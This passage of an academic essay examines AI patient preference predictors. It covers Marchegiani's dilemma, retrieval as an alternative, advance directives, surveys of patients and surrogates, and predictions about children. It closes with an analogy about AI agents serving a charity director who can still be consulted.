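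But she may be mistaken about what dialysis is like. Sobel's defence of informed desires supports correcting this kind of mistake, because she fears a life she has imagined wrongly. Healthy people's estimates rise when they think about adaptation, which suggests that part of the gap comes from an error they would want to correct themselves.

The rest of the gap may come from a change in what people care about, and correcting errors does not justify imposing such a change. *Adaptation and illness severity* also lists denial as a possible form of adaptation. If a patient feels better about an illness because she no longer admits what she has lost, her earlier self might reasonably refuse to be guided by her later view. Quality-of-life ratings cannot distinguish corrected errors from changed values or denial, and collecting more of them would not settle whether the earlier or later self should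 decide.

The dispute matters most for patients whom doctors expect to wake with a disability, and less for S, who may lack the awareness needed to adapt.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised predictors fail whether or not a patient's records contain evidence of what the patient would want. Such a predictor should be accurate and should base its answer on the patient's own beliefs and values. Marchegiani thinks it can do both only if the records contain relevant statements, such as a conversation about life support or a reflection on religion and medicine.

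If the records contain such statements, relatives and doctors can read them, and the predictor is unnecessary. It is also worse than the originals, because fine-tuning removes their context. A remark about never wanting to live on machines may have been a joke, or the patient may have made it fifteen years ago after a bad day at work. Relatives and doctors need to see the original message to take this into account, because the model's answer doesn't show it.

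If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer. Marchegiani imagines a patient who orders Chinese food and watches horror films. The model may have learned that people with these habits tend to refuse life support, and so predict that this patient would refuse it. Even if the prediction is right, it relies on what other people want, as Rid and Wendler's predictor does. The personalised version is more misleading because it may sound like the patient, and a grieving family may not realise that the answer came from strangers' data.

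Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a *Patient Preference Retriever*. It would search the patient's records for relevant passages and quote them with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose a treatment. The family and doctors would then decide what the passages meant.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) had defended their proposal a month earlier in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They were answering earlier critics, but several of their replies also apply to Marchegiani. They argue that only experiments can show whether a personalised model is accurate enough, and that the fair comparison is with relatives, who are also sensitive to how a question is framed. Nobody can confirm a prediction about an incapacitated patient, because the patient may die, or may recover but have changed too much to say what they would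 have wanted before. Earp and colleagues therefore propose asking competent people about hypothetical cases and comparing their answers with the predictions of relatives and models. Where possible, researchers could also question people shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover.

They also cite the finding by Park and colleagues that digital twins reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as consistently as the people themselves did. Responding to an earlier use of this study, Marchegiani points out that the twins had a whole interview in their prompt, which is different from fine-tuning a model on years of messages. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but a weaker objection to personalised prediction in general, because developers could also put selected records in a prompt.

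The dilemma seems to leave out a common case, in which the records contain many weak clues and no clear statement. Suppose eleven independent facts about a patient each point to the right choice 60% of the time. Going with the majority would be right about 75% of the time, although no single fact would persuade anyone. Real clues overlap, so the gain would be smaller. But Ellis and Huang found that an AI could use 13 of a person's past choices between lotteries to predict their new ones, and a family given the same list would probably struggle to do so.

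Marchegiani could answer that a model learns from other people how to interpret such clues, so its prediction would still not rest on the patient's own values. This objection is strong if a decision has to follow the patient's reasons, but weaker if the main aim is to give the patient the treatment they would have chosen.

A retriever has the advantage that families can check its output, but they would still have to interpret it, and surrogates are wrong about a third of the time. Researchers could test whether surrogates do better with the retrieved passages in front of them. Neither tool solves the problem of adaptation, because a patient who never wrote about living with an illness has left nothing about it to retrieve.

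### Helping people choose in advance

Funer and Hempeler would rather reduce the number of patients whose wishes others have to predict. They want more investment in digital tools that help people plan their care while they can still decide. Some existing tools describe possible future conditions, help users talk to their families and record their choices.

Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for preferring a recorded choice to a prediction. A recorded choice is more direct evidence of what the patient wants, and it is something the patient has done. They borrow the second reason from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". S would have exercised authority over her treatment by signing a directive, but she did not do so by writing emails, even though a model could infer the same preference from them.

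This proposal has practical limits, because many people avoid the subject and existing directives are often too vague for the decision that arises. Directives also depend on how well healthy people can imagine illness. One of Sim and colleagues' participants could not say whether she would want resuscitation without knowing how much she would be suffering, and she wanted the agent to describe the symptoms and the chances of recovery. A planning tool could show people how others came to feel about a condition after living with it, so that they could allow for adaptation when writing their own instructions.

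Prediction can help here too. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a personalised model could draft a directive for the person to correct and approve. The person could then reject the prediction. But people might approve a plausible draft without much thought, as may have happened in the nine cases where participants accepted the opposite of their own choice. Asking them to write down their wishes before they see the draft, as Sim and colleagues did, at least makes any change visible.

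### What patients, relatives and doctors think

People seem willing to have a predictor involved in their care. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) summarises a survey in which Wendler and colleagues asked 1,169 people what they would want if a car accident left them unable to make decisions. Of these, 78.9% supported including a predictor in the decision and 15.2% opposed it. Supporters hoped it would make their treatment fit their preferences better or spare their families some of the burden.

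*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using predictors but wanted surrogates to determine how treatment decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. Refolo and colleagues also describe a survey of German anaesthetists and internists, who had significant concerns about AI predictors.

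The large survey appeared in 2016 and was about predictions from population data, so it does not show that people would let a language model read their private messages. Its questions were also about including a predictor in a decision, a much weaker role than deciding alone. Still, a patient who agreed to a predictor in advance would have authorised its use.

### Children whose preferences are still forming

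Predictors for adults are meant to reconstruct what someone wanted before they lost the capacity to decide. Wilkinson and colleagues consider a predictor for children, which would have to forecast what a child will want as an adult. Their main case is Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure who will probably die within months without a transplant. She refuses the operation, understands the consequences and says she will not change her mind. They base the case on a real girl who later accepted a transplant and said at 18 that she was glad.

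A prediction about the adult Hannah could be about what she would choose if she could go back and decide for her younger self, or about whether she will be glad of the decision others made. These predictions can differ because the treatment may change her. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish self-reinforcing preferences, where people come to favour whichever option they received, from self-negating ones, where they come to wish they had received the other. Howard's objection to relying on predicted approval would apply to any choice about treatment that became part of an adolescent's identity.

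Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that being allowed to refuse may have given Hannah the space to reconsider, and that she might have kept opposing a transplant if doctors had forced it on her. So if doctors had overruled her because a model predicted she would come to accept the operation, overruling her could have made the prediction false.

The evidence would also be lopsided, because children who receive a transplant may live to say they are glad, but those who refuse and die can never say whether they would have stood by their choice. Researchers would have to wait years to check any prediction, and then decide whether the patient's view at 18, at 40 or near the end of life should count.

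Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that these predictions cannot support substituted judgment for Hannah as they might for an incapacitated adult, who once had the authority to decide. Hannah's future self does not yet exist, and may never exist if she refuses. Her predicted views could still help adults judge her best interests, but even an accurate forecast would not establish what is best for her, since she might grow up to approve of a decision that was bad for her. Wilkinson and colleagues see the most promise when a child cannot fully decide now but will be able to later.

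On the standard view, competent adults have a right to be wrong, so they may refuse treatment even if doctors are certain they will regret refusing. Under this view, Hannah also has that right if she already has an adult's capacity to decide, although courts have sometimes overruled adolescents who refused life-saving treatment. Wilkinson and colleagues would still tell competent patients about a reliable forecast, so that they could take it into account.

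### Principals who can still be asked

The charity director is in the position of a competent adult patient. Her agents may tell her that she will probably regret dropping the clinic, but the medical case for acting on predictions does not justify acting on this one without her. That case applies when relatives are the best alternative source, so a predictor that is right 71% of the time can be an improvement if they are right 68% of the time. The director can answer for herself, and 71% is poor compared with her own answer, at least for decisions important enough to justify asking her.

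Medicine offers a closer parallel when she is briefly out of reach. If a payment to the clinic falls due while she is in surgery, the agents could follow the same steps as doctors. They would first look for instructions she had given for such a case, then act on what she would probably want, preferring a step she could reverse when she woke up. She could prepare by listing the decisions the agents may make without her.

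The findings on adaptation apply to her more directly. They show that living with an outcome can change people's judgments in a direction that others' experience helps to predict. Her agents could tell her how other directors came to feel after cutting old partners, and let her decide how much that should count.
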